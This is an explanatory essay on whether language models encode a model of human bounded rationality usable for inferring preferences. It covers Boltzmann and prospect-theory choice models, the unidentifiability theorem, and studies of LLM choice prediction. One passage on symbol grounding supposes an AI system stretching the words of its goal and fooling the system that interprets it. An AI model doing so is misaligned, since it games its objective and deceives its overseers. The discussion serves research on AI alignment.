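# Do Pretrained Language Models Already Encode a Usable Model of Human Bounded Rationality?

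## What is a rationality model, and why does inferring preferences need one?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists infer tastes from purchases, and recommendation systems infer them from clicks. The best-known version in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function is a numerical description of what the person wants. The search is harder because people don't always act in ways that achieve their aims. They decide with limited time, attention, memory and computing power, which researchers call bounded rationality, and many of their errors are systematic.

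A program that infers people's preferences from their actions needs a rule for how preferences lead to actions, including mistaken ones. This rule, called a rationality model, gives the probability of each action for a person with given preferences in a given situation. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, call it a planner. Using the rule to predict choices from preferences is forward prediction, and using it to infer preferences from choices is inverse inference.

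Researchers have written rationality models by hand, mostly for narrow kinds of decisions. A language model trained on human writing might already contain a much broader one, since that writing includes many examples of people choosing badly and of others explaining why.

### One gamble, two readings

Suppose a person chooses ten times between a sure $6 and a ticket with a 5% chance of $100, and takes the ticket every time. The ticket pays 0.05 × $100 = $5 on average, so each choice gives up an average of $1.

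An observer who assumes that people choose by expected value has to explain the missing dollar, and the obvious inference is that the person enjoys gambling.

A second observer, who knows some psychology, concludes that the ticket-taker has an ordinary wish for money but gives too much weight to a 5% chance of getting it. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums to find the sum each student considered as good as each gamble. The median was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, nearly three times the expected value, and $78 for a 95% chance, well below the expected $95. A general love of gambling cannot explain both figures. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, point out that the way people value money cannot explain them either, because the pattern holds over a wide range of sums. They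 attribute it to people giving small chances too much weight and moderate or large ones too little.

Suppose each observer builds a helper to make these choices on the person's behalf. The first helper takes the ticket every time, and might look for more tickets to buy. The second takes the $6. After a hundred rounds, the second has collected $600 and the first about $500, though luck could make the first total quite a bit higher or lower. The ten observed choices are the same whether or not the person loves gambling, but if they do, the second helper has taken away something they enjoy for an average gain of about a dollar a round.

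Losses make the first reading even stranger. The same students would pay a median of $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $5. Someone like this may well buy both lottery tickets and overpriced insurance, and an observer who considered only expected value would have to conclude that the same person both loves and dreads risk.

Decision analysts, who advise people on medical and financial choices, faced this problem long before anyone posed it to a language model. They ask a client about simple gambles, derive the client's utilities from the answers, and recommend whatever maximises expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, observed that the derived utilities are wrong if clients do not follow expected utility when they answer. Two standard ways of asking gave systematically different utilities. Bleichrodt and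 colleagues corrected the answers for the known biases before computing any advice, and in their experiment the discrepancy disappeared.

### The Boltzmann rule and how to invert it

The usual rationality model in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that, for a simple choice c from a set of options, comes to

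P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. The single parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best; a wider margin means a lower β.

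Bayes' rule turns the formula round. If P(r) is how plausible a reward function was beforehand, then after seeing the choice c its plausibility is

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the candidate reward functions add up to one. The rationality model enters as P(c | r), and everything the observer learns from the choice comes through that term.

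Suppose that in the ticket example reward is measured in dollars and β is 1. A person who cares only about money values the ticket at 5 and the sure sum at 6, so they take the ticket with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. A person who also gets $3 worth of pleasure from gambling values the ticket at 8 and takes it with probability 88%. Each time the person takes a ticket, the odds that they have this taste for gambling are multiplied by about 3.3. An observer who initially gave the taste a 1% chance would think it slightly more likely than not after four tickets, and would put the odds at roughly 1,400 to one after ten.

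Adjusting β does not solve this problem. Under the Boltzmann rule, a better option is never less likely than a worse one, so a person who cares only about money should take the ticket at most half the time, and reaches half only at β = 0, where choices are random. If the person keeps taking the ticket, the observer can only explain it by revising the inferred reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found the same limit in simulations comparing reward inference with β fixed at 1, with β fitted to the person, and with the true model of the person's bias. Fitting β was useful, but no value of β could always reproduce systematically biased behaviour.

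The rule persists because it is simple and the alternatives require more knowledge. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate list the most common models as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the related causal entropy maximisation. They consider the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour far more complex than any of these. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice can severely damage inference in simulation.

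### Prospect theory as a richer rule

Prospect theory, the account that Tversky and Kahneman developed, replaces both ingredients of expected value. In place of the sum of money x it puts a value function, defined on gains and losses from where the person now stands:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α for losses

Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median α of 0.88, which makes each extra dollar count slightly less than the one before, and a median λ of 2.25, so that a loss weighs a little over twice as much as an equal gain. In place of the probability p it puts a decision weight:

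w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A gamble with a single prize is then worth w(p) · v(x). (With several prizes the 1992 version applies w to the chance of getting at least a given amount and takes differences.)

For the ticket, 0.05^0.61 is about 0.161 and 0.95^0.61 is about 0.969. Their sum raised to the power 1/0.61 is about 1.22, and dividing 0.161 by 1.22 gives a weight of about 0.13. The person therefore treats a 5% chance roughly as if it were a 13% chance. The ticket's value is 0.13 × 57.5, or about 7.6, compared with 4.8 for the sure $6. In dollars, the ticket is worth about $10 to such a person. The students gave $14, so the fitted curve underestimates how much they valued this gamble. For the 95% chance, the curve gives $77, compared with an observed $78.

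Prospect theory supplies the values and has no noise of its own, so modellers commonly feed its values into the Boltzmann formula. Doing that with β = 1 completes the comparison:

| Reading of the person | Ticket | Sure $6 | Chance of taking the ticket | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money, weighs chances correctly | 5 | 6 | 27% | 2 in a million |
| Wants money and enjoys gambling, weighs chances correctly | 8 | 6 | 88% | 28% |
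| Wants money, overweights small chances | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94% | 53% |

The lower two rows both fit the data, but they imply opposite ways to help the person. The gap between 88% and 94% means little, since it would close if the pleasure of gambling were worth $3.74 instead of $3. Offering the person a choice between a 95% chance of $100 and a sure $80 would better distinguish the two explanations. Someone who loves gambling should take the gamble, and someone who chooses as prospect theory predicts should take the $80. Even then, someone could propose a special fondness for long shots that mimics the weighting function wherever it matters. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether the overweighting is a mistake or a taste. Calling it a mistake requires a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as an error.

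Richer rules of this sort have been useful outside laboratory gambling experiments. In the user studies of *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a prospect-theory model predicted people's suboptimal choices better than a noisily rational model, and robots that used the prospect-theory model worked with people more safely and efficiently.

### Bias, noise and what more data can do

These examples involve two kinds of error. Choice noise is variation in a person's choices when they face the same problem again. Systematic bias is error that recurs in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman's students showed both. When they priced six of the gambles again in a later session, their two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. Yet 22 of the 25 students were risk-seeking for unlikely gains and risk-averse for likely ones, and the reverse for losses.

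Repeated observations reduce the uncertainty caused by random errors. If the errors are independent, a hundred repeats of a choice are enough to estimate the rate at which the person takes the ticket to within about five percentage points, and ten thousand are enough to estimate it to within half a point. But repetition doesn't remove a bias, because the bias changes the rate being estimated. With more repeats, an observer whose rationality model lacks the bias becomes more confident in the wrong reward, as the odds of 1,400 to one above already suggest.

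Steinhardt and Evans considered Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. They gave her daily choices to two inference programs. One assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. The other allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives immediate costs and pleasures outsized weight and so keeps postponing work she cares about. After six days of delay, the noise-only program assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. The other program never did. When she finally did the work, the noise-only program inferred that her choices had been extremely random, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value.

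More varied data can help, provided that the right kind of bias is among the candidates the observer considers. Even errors that look like pure noise are harmless only if they are equally strong everywhere. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three items whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. In every pair, people pick the better item more than half the time, but they notice the gap between the second and third items far more readily than the gaps involving the first. Even with unlimited data, a standard Boltzmann-type fit ranks the second item above the best one, because it treats a weak majority as evidence of a small difference in value when the difference was only hard to see.

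### What a language model offers

A language model begins as a base model, a neural network pretrained on an enormous amount of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the opening of a forum post about lottery tickets, a base model continues it as such a post might go on. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk about AI safety, sketches how pretraining might produce a rationality model as a by-product. Much text records what people did next, and one good way to predict that is to guess a person's goal and work out what someone with that goal would do. A network could learn to do this without being trained for it specifically, because it would improve the network's predictions.

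Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers typically train it on sample conversations and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring ones. Developers also train reasoning models on problems with checkable solutions. All this training is meant to produce good answers, and a good answer to the ticket problem is to take the $6. Whether it also weakens whatever the base model had learned about people who take the ticket is an empirical question.

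Post-training also uses the Boltzmann rule, usually in a form that models human error poorly, even though the language model being trained might contain a good model of it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scoring model typically uses one fixed β, which treats every departure from the rater's true preference as uniform noise.

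To get a choice probability from a language model, an experimenter describes the two options in words, labels them A and B, and ends the text where the answer should come. The model then computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, including the two labels. Softmax turns the two labels' logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their total, so logits of 2 and 1 give 73% and 27%. This is the same arithmetic as the Boltzmann formula, but a logit doesn't necessarily measure anyone's reward. Horter and colleagues used this method to have a small model judge which of two answers was more biased, and showed it each pair in both orders because models can favour an answer for its position. The experimenter can then score the probabilities by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability given to what the person did), where lower is better.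 If the person took the ticket, giving that choice 94% scores 0.06, while giving it 27% scores 1.31.

### Three claims inside one question

The idea that language models already encode a usable model of human bounded rationality involves at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim about prediction is that a model, given a description of a situation, assigns each choice a probability close to the rate at which people make it, including choices that are mistakes. Anyone with human choice data and access to the model's probabilities can check this claim.

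A claim about representation concerns a network's embeddings, the long lists of numbers it turns inputs into. These might contain information about human error that doesn't show up in the network's answers. For example, the embeddings of an assistant that always recommends the $6 might still contain a fair estimate of how many people would take the ticket. *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) tested answers and embeddings separately. It took choice rates from the probabilities that LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct gave to its stated choices, and measured how much of the variation in human choices the model's embeddings could explain.

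The recovery claim is that someone could substitute the model for P(c | r) in Bayes' rule and infer people's preferences. Good prediction is not enough for that. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Their own program includes an explicit model of temptation. Given a person who ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, it assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, while a version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Paul Christiano argues more generally that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour yields a perfect imitation of it, and that to do better than the person, a helper must identify which parts of the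 behaviour to leave out.

One shortcut would be to skip the inversion and ask the language model what the person wants. Dragan thought this was promising in 2024, but showed a model of the time reversing its answer to a moral question depending on whether the prompt also asked for an explanation. A language model used as a rationality model has a more specific task. It must take the preferences as an input and correctly predict how often a person who wants only money would take the ticket, and how often a person who loves gambling would.

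## Why can behaviour alone not reveal the rationality model, and what might a language model add?

Someone who chooses a lottery ticket ten times might enjoy gambling or might overweight small chances, and the choices alone don't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity remains however much behaviour is observed. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every possible situation could not work out from that alone both what they want and how they go wrong.

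### Any reward fits any behaviour

In their setting, a policy lists the action a person takes in each situation, and a reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p is a rationality model without noise that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Together p and R describe a person, and they fit the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One example, which proves the claim, is the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

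A case with two actions shows how little behaviour rules out. Suppose a person's only choice is between the ticket and the sure $6, and they prefer one or the other. A planner assigns an action to each possible preference, so there are four possible planners.

| Planner | If the person prefers the ticket | If the person prefers the $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | ticket | $6 |
| Picks the worse option | $6 | ticket |
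| Always takes the ticket | ticket | ticket |
| Always takes the $6 | $6 | $6 |

The person takes the ticket, which eliminates four of the eight combinations and leaves two in each column. An observer who started with no opinion about the planner, and thought the two preferences equally likely, still thinks them equally likely.

Observing behaviour in more situations doesn't help. With N possible policies and M candidate reward functions, there are N^M planners, and N^(M−1) of them turn any given reward function into the observed policy. This number is the same for every reward function, so an observer who considers all planners equally likely learns nothing about the reward. The likelihood P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p) can't be calculated without P(p), the prior probability of each way of being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that facts about what is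 can't alone establish what ought to be.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward changes nobody's choices, so an observer doesn't need to tell R from 2R. Two different reward functions may lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough other environments can separate them. Observing more environments doesn't separate an odd preference from an odd planner, and a helper that acts on the wrong one can serve the person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall. In the ticket example, a helper can do no better than toss a coin, which gives the person the wrong option half the time.

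### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then built three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy at all:

- An indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing and takes tickets by reflex.
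- A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they get.
- An anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does. The person hates taking tickets and infallibly does what they hate.

All three are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. Start from the shortest program for the pair that people would consider correct. A short extra instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, makes it a program for the policy, and another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So

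K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(correct pair) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the extra instructions. (This assumes an ordinary programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character name.)

A similar argument applies to the pair (−p, −R), in which the reward is the opposite of what the person really wants and the planner reverses it again. This pair differs from the correct one by little more than two minus signs. A helper that adopted it would work to give the person the worst outcome available.

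Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference, because the indifferent planner does not use the reward and so runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's would favour the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still admit hybrids, such as one that attributes behaviour to reflex in half of all situations and to pure desire in the rest.

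The inequality shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that they are simpler than the correct pair. If the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour uses their real preferences and habits of thought, a search for the simplest pair would find the correct one first. Critics add that the argument, if it worked, would also apply to physics. One could describe the history of the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists every event, which is the counterpart of the indifferent planner, but physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

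Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct pair is more complex, but they label this a conjecture. The correct pair has to specify how large each bias is in every situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of behaviour can record those prices without specifying how much of each one is error. Armstrong and the critics disagree about whether that extra information follows from the behaviour in some simple way, and nobody has settled the question.

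The mirror-image explanation, which reverses both the planner and the reward, is the harder problem for the critics. In physics, reversing a law and then reversing it back is harmless because the predictions stay the same. But a helper takes the reward and discards the planner, so the reward's sign matters a great deal.

Information about how someone reached a decision could help distinguish between explanations that fit the decision itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand, which only an unlikely set of cards could beat. Her opponent Bob has been betting as though he holds those cards, and she calls. She may have judged by the odds and expected to win, in which case she presumably wants the money, or judged by Bob's betting and expected to lose, in which case she perhaps wants to flatter him. Inspecting the decision process in her head would distinguish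 the two, provided the observer could tell which part represented the cards and which represented Bob.

### Learning the errors from demonstrations

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner, so in practice we need to know how few assumptions are enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people in random mazes on a 14 × 14 grid. Seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a step sometimes went sideways instead of in the chosen direction.

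One of the simulated demonstrators planned optimally and five had biases. A naive hyperbolic discounter headed for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way. A sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer and more dangerous route around it. A myopic demonstrator never noticed distant rewards. An overconfident one walked close to penalties because it underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one made needless detours. Adding Boltzmann noise to each of these six produced six more demonstrators.

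Shah and colleagues represented the unknown planner with a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a maze and a reward function and outputs action probabilities. If the rewards are known, training can adjust the network until its predicted actions match the observed ones. Training can also hold the network fixed and adjust a guess at the rewards until the actions match.

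Every version of the algorithm assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in all the mazes. That assumption can't distinguish a demonstrator who seeks rewards from one who avoids them when the rewards have the opposite sign, so each version added another. One assumed that some rewards were known. It learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other had no known rewards and assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It first trained a network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the guessed rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

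Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the reward it inferred and measuring the share of the available true reward that the plan earned. Averaged over the twelve demonstrators, the algorithm with known rewards earned 89.5% and the one that assumed near-optimality earned 86.4%. The same network earned 79.7% when they trained it to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect optimality.

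They also measured how well each inferred planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. The results for the optimal demonstrator show how far prediction and recovery can come apart:

| Method | Actions predicted in new mazes | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together, no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
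| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact optimal planner, written by hand | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted actions best recovered almost nothing about the reward, while the one that predicted them worst recovered nearly all of it. High accuracy is difficult for any method in these mazes because several actions are often equally good. The method with no starting assumption also earned the same 2.6% with every demonstrator, as one would expect if the network had explained all the behaviour through the planner and left the reward meaningless, much like the indifferent pair.

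The handwritten planner did so well because it matched the demonstrator. It earned 8.7% when applied to an otherwise optimal demonstrator with Boltzmann noise, while the algorithm with known rewards earned 91.4%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended a model between fully flexible and handwritten. Their demonstrators were all simulated, and they acknowledged that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

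Other assumptions can make the problem solvable. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who chooses poorly at first because they are still learning. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences when the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, or when the learner approaches Boltzmann-rational choice. It also shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

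### Watching and intervening

A bias that never fades is harder to detect. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who chooses repeatedly among slot machines and learns from the results, while an observer sees the choices and none of the payouts. The user may misperceive those payouts. In the simplest version, a win registers as a win with probability u and a loss registers as a win with probability v, so a machine that really pays out with probability μ appears to pay with probability

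ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

To a biased user with u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, machines that pay 50% and 80% of the time look like machines that pay 60% and 78%. An unbiased user whose machines actually pay 60% and 78% would make the same choices with the same probabilities, no matter how many choices are recorded. So no method can use the choices alone to tell a biased user from an unbiased one in a different environment. In simulations, several classifiers scored 50%, while an observer who could also see the payouts gradually learned which user was which.

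*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a more general version of this limit. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records of a person, but the person would prefer a different action in each. A procedure that uses only the records behaves identically in both worlds, so if it is right 70% of the time in one, it is right at most 30% of the time in the other. A reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a justified assumption about which worlds are possible can overcome this limit, but more records of the same kind cannot.

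Biechy and colleagues show how an intervention can reveal confirmation bias, which they model as a tendency to overlook losses that grows as the user becomes surer of a machine. The observer makes the user's favourite machine fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased user keeps playing it. In their simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to make the two users' next choices almost completely different. A gentler version, which let users choose freely and interfered only when they picked that machine, took 27 rounds and exposed an unbiased user to about ten failures.

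They consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and would prohibit fabricated outcomes altogether. The method also fails when the user has a fixed misperception in which they never mistake a loss for a win. It is still unknown whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias. Their problem is also easier than the general one, because misreading a slot machine is plainly a mistake about facts, whereas no number of forced failures would show whether someone who enjoys long shots is making an error.

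### Armstrong's proposal

People infer one another's goals and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a reasonable decision. Armstrong argues that they share these assumptions because they judge others with much the same mental machinery they use to judge themselves, and this machinery is similar across people.

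Armstrong later proposed that language models have absorbed these normative assumptions from human text. His proposal grew out of an objection by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed to a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but he had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes won anyway. The moves alone don't distinguish the two cases, but someone who knows about prize money and children can tell them apart from the setting.

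Armstrong tried this on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He described Kasparov making a weak queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did, and mentioned the money and the prestige. Armstrong then changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, whom Kasparov was trying to encourage to play. The move was the same, but the model answered that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

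No rule that looks only at moves could give both answers, so the model was using information that, by the theorem, moves alone cannot supply. The test is weak evidence about human error, though. The second prompt states that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter, which nearly states the answer. Armstrong tried a few other examples, which he chose because they were obvious to people. None required the model to judge how likely a particular mistake was.

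Armstrong's main reservation was about symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. A model might handle sentences about human flourishing perfectly while a system that acts on them applies "human" or "flourishing" to different things. One reply was that text reflects the world closely enough for this to be a minor obstacle. Armstrong answered that a system with a goal stated in words gains by stretching the words, since flourishing is easier to achieve under a looser definition. The other commenter thought this would happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled how it was interpreted. Armstrong thought that separating these roles would not remove the danger, because the system pursuing the goal could still fool the one interpreting it.

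Another commenter suggested using the model in the opposite direction, to predict behaviour from a stated reward function, and then inverting it to recover the reward. The commenter argued that text explaining people's actions by what they wanted is fairly rare and often wrong, while plain descriptions of behaviour are easier to write. One difficulty is that the reward function would have to be in words for the language model to read and in numbers for another program to maximise. Another is that people's real preferences may not resemble anything anyone has written down.

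A further reply compared two versions of GPT-3 on the same prompts. The version OpenAI had trained with human feedback gave answers like those Armstrong reported, while the original version produced varied, imaginative and mostly unhelpful text. The people who gave the feedback may therefore have supplied some of the normative assumptions. But the original version was not trained to answer questions, so its unhelpful text is weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

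### A predictor of choices is not yet a rationality model

Even complete knowledge of what people will do leaves open the problem of working out what they want. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants, and Christiano considered it wide open. Machine-learning researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts, which does not help here because the table already gives perfect predictions. Christiano thought simple models of error were good enough in narrow domains such as driving across town, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

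A language model that predicts choices well is an approximation to Christiano's table. Suppose it correctly predicts that 60% of people will take the ticket. Perhaps 60% of people love gambling and everyone chooses perfectly. Perhaps everyone wants only money and misjudges the odds 60% of the time. The prediction is a total,

P(ticket) = Σ P(ticket | r) · P(r)

summed over the reward functions people might have, and a rationality model is the term P(ticket | r) inside it. Very different rationality models give the same 60% when combined with different assumptions about how common each preference is.

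Economists similarly distinguish "reduced-form" models, which only summarise behaviour, from "structural" models, which recover the preferences and beliefs behind it (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For instance, Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales are little guide to what would happen under a low tax. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their behaviour under different taxes. To do that, they had to assume that owners choose rationally, which is the kind of assumption the theorem requires.

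Any predictor can also be trivially turned into a reward function. Rawat and Rust note that using the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward reproduces behaviour perfectly, yet this reward still differs from the true one. If people take the ticket 60% of the time and the $6 otherwise, rewards of ln 0.6 for the ticket and ln 0.4 for the $6 reproduce those rates exactly under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. This is the greedy pair with noise added. Treating a language model's log-probabilities as a measure of what people want would be the same procedure, and would count every common mistake as a desire.

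A language model has one advantage over Christiano's table, because someone can state the preferences in the prompt. If someone asks how often a person who cares only about money would take the ticket, the model has to estimate P(ticket | r) itself. It can draw on text in which people regret purchases, give advice and explain each other's blunders. Such text separates what people want from the mistakes they make, which a record of choices cannot do. Armstrong's post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes attributing beliefs and desires to someone in order to predict them from attributing preferences in order to satisfy them. Human writing contains many examples of both.

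None of this contradicts the theorem, because the text supplies the missing assumptions. But people make different assumptions, so it matters whose the model learns. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which answers to a classic puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A language model is trained on text from people who disagree in this way. For example, some writers think buying a lottery ticket is a mathematical mistake, while others think a few dollars is a fair price for a week of daydreaming.

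## How well do prompted language models predict human choices?

To test how well a language model predicts people's mistakes, researchers need a large record of what people chose when a better option was available. For gambles, several teams have used choices13k, a dataset that Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected and described in 2021. It contains 13,006 problems much like the choice between the ticket and the sure $6. At least 15 people answered each problem five times, and the dataset gives the share of answers for each option.

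Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on 9,831 of these problems. They left out problems that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback. In each prompt, they described two gambling machines and asked the model either to predict which one a person would choose, to predict what share of people would choose each, or to choose one as a participant would. The model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first, a method called chain of thought.

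The prompts stated that the person had "the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Stating this preference brings the test close to what preference inference needs, but it also encourages the model to calculate which machine pays more, since that is the obvious way to predict the choices of someone trying to maximise dollars.

The payment rule may also have made some choices sensible even though they look like errors against expected value. According to the prompts, participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, and nothing if they lost. Losses therefore cost them nothing, and the machine with the higher expected value did not always offer the higher expected bonus. For example, an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15 is worth only $2.50 on average, less than a sure $5, but its average bonus is $1, compared with 50 cents for the sure $5.

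### Too rational with reasoning, careless without it

With chain of thought, the stronger models mostly calculated expected value. GPT-4o's predictions of what a person would choose had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the machine with the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The correlation for the weakest model, the smaller Llama, was 0.57. Results were similar when the models chose as participants, so asking them to imitate a person did not make them reproduce human errors.

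Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models predict more rational choices than people make. Writers and editors remove many mistakes from text before publishing it, so models train on fewer of them. People also expect others to be more rational than they are. In a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, people correctly predicted whether others would seek or avoid risk, but underestimated how strongly they would do so. A model trained on human writing may have learned what people believe about each other's choices instead of how they choose. Liu and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody had asked people to predict the choices recorded in the choices13k dataset.

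The models made a different mistake when they had to answer immediately. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions. The best fit was a mixture of two approaches, one that weighed probabilities correctly and one that almost ignored them. Treating all outcomes as equally likely makes a 5% chance of $100 worth $50, and a 95% chance worth the same. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued these gambles at $14 and $78. Ignoring the probabilities therefore overvalues the first gamble and undervalues the second, as people do, but by much more.

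### What a correlation of 0.6 is worth

With reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and the larger Llama were far more rational than people, yet their predictions correlated with human choices at 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.48 for the expected-value rule. Their predictions seem to capture something about human choice that the rule leaves out.

The correlation of 0.48 and those of 0.61 to 0.64 are probably on different scales. When two sets of yes-or-no answers are evenly balanced, the correlation between them is 1 minus twice the rate at which they disagree. The reported error between people and the expected-value rule is 0.258, and 1 − 2 × 0.258 is 0.484, which matches the reported correlation. So the 0.48 seems to be calculated from yes-or-no answers, based on which machine most people chose. The figures of 0.61 to 0.64 are based on the share of people who chose each machine. Shares carry more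 information because people tend to agree more when one machine is much better.

The same arithmetic shows that GPT-4o departed from the expected-value rule on only 2.8% of problems, or about 270. That is too few to explain the gap between 0.48 and 0.61, unless people were almost unanimous on nearly all of them. The expected-value rule would probably reach about 0.6 too if it were also scored against shares. If so, the models' correlation with people mostly reflects people's tendency to choose the better machine.

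It is harder to predict when people will choose the option with the lower expected value. By the same reading of the figures, most people chose that option on about 26% of the problems, or roughly 2,500. GPT-4o predicted that choice only about 270 times, so it can have correctly predicted at most about one in nine of these cases.

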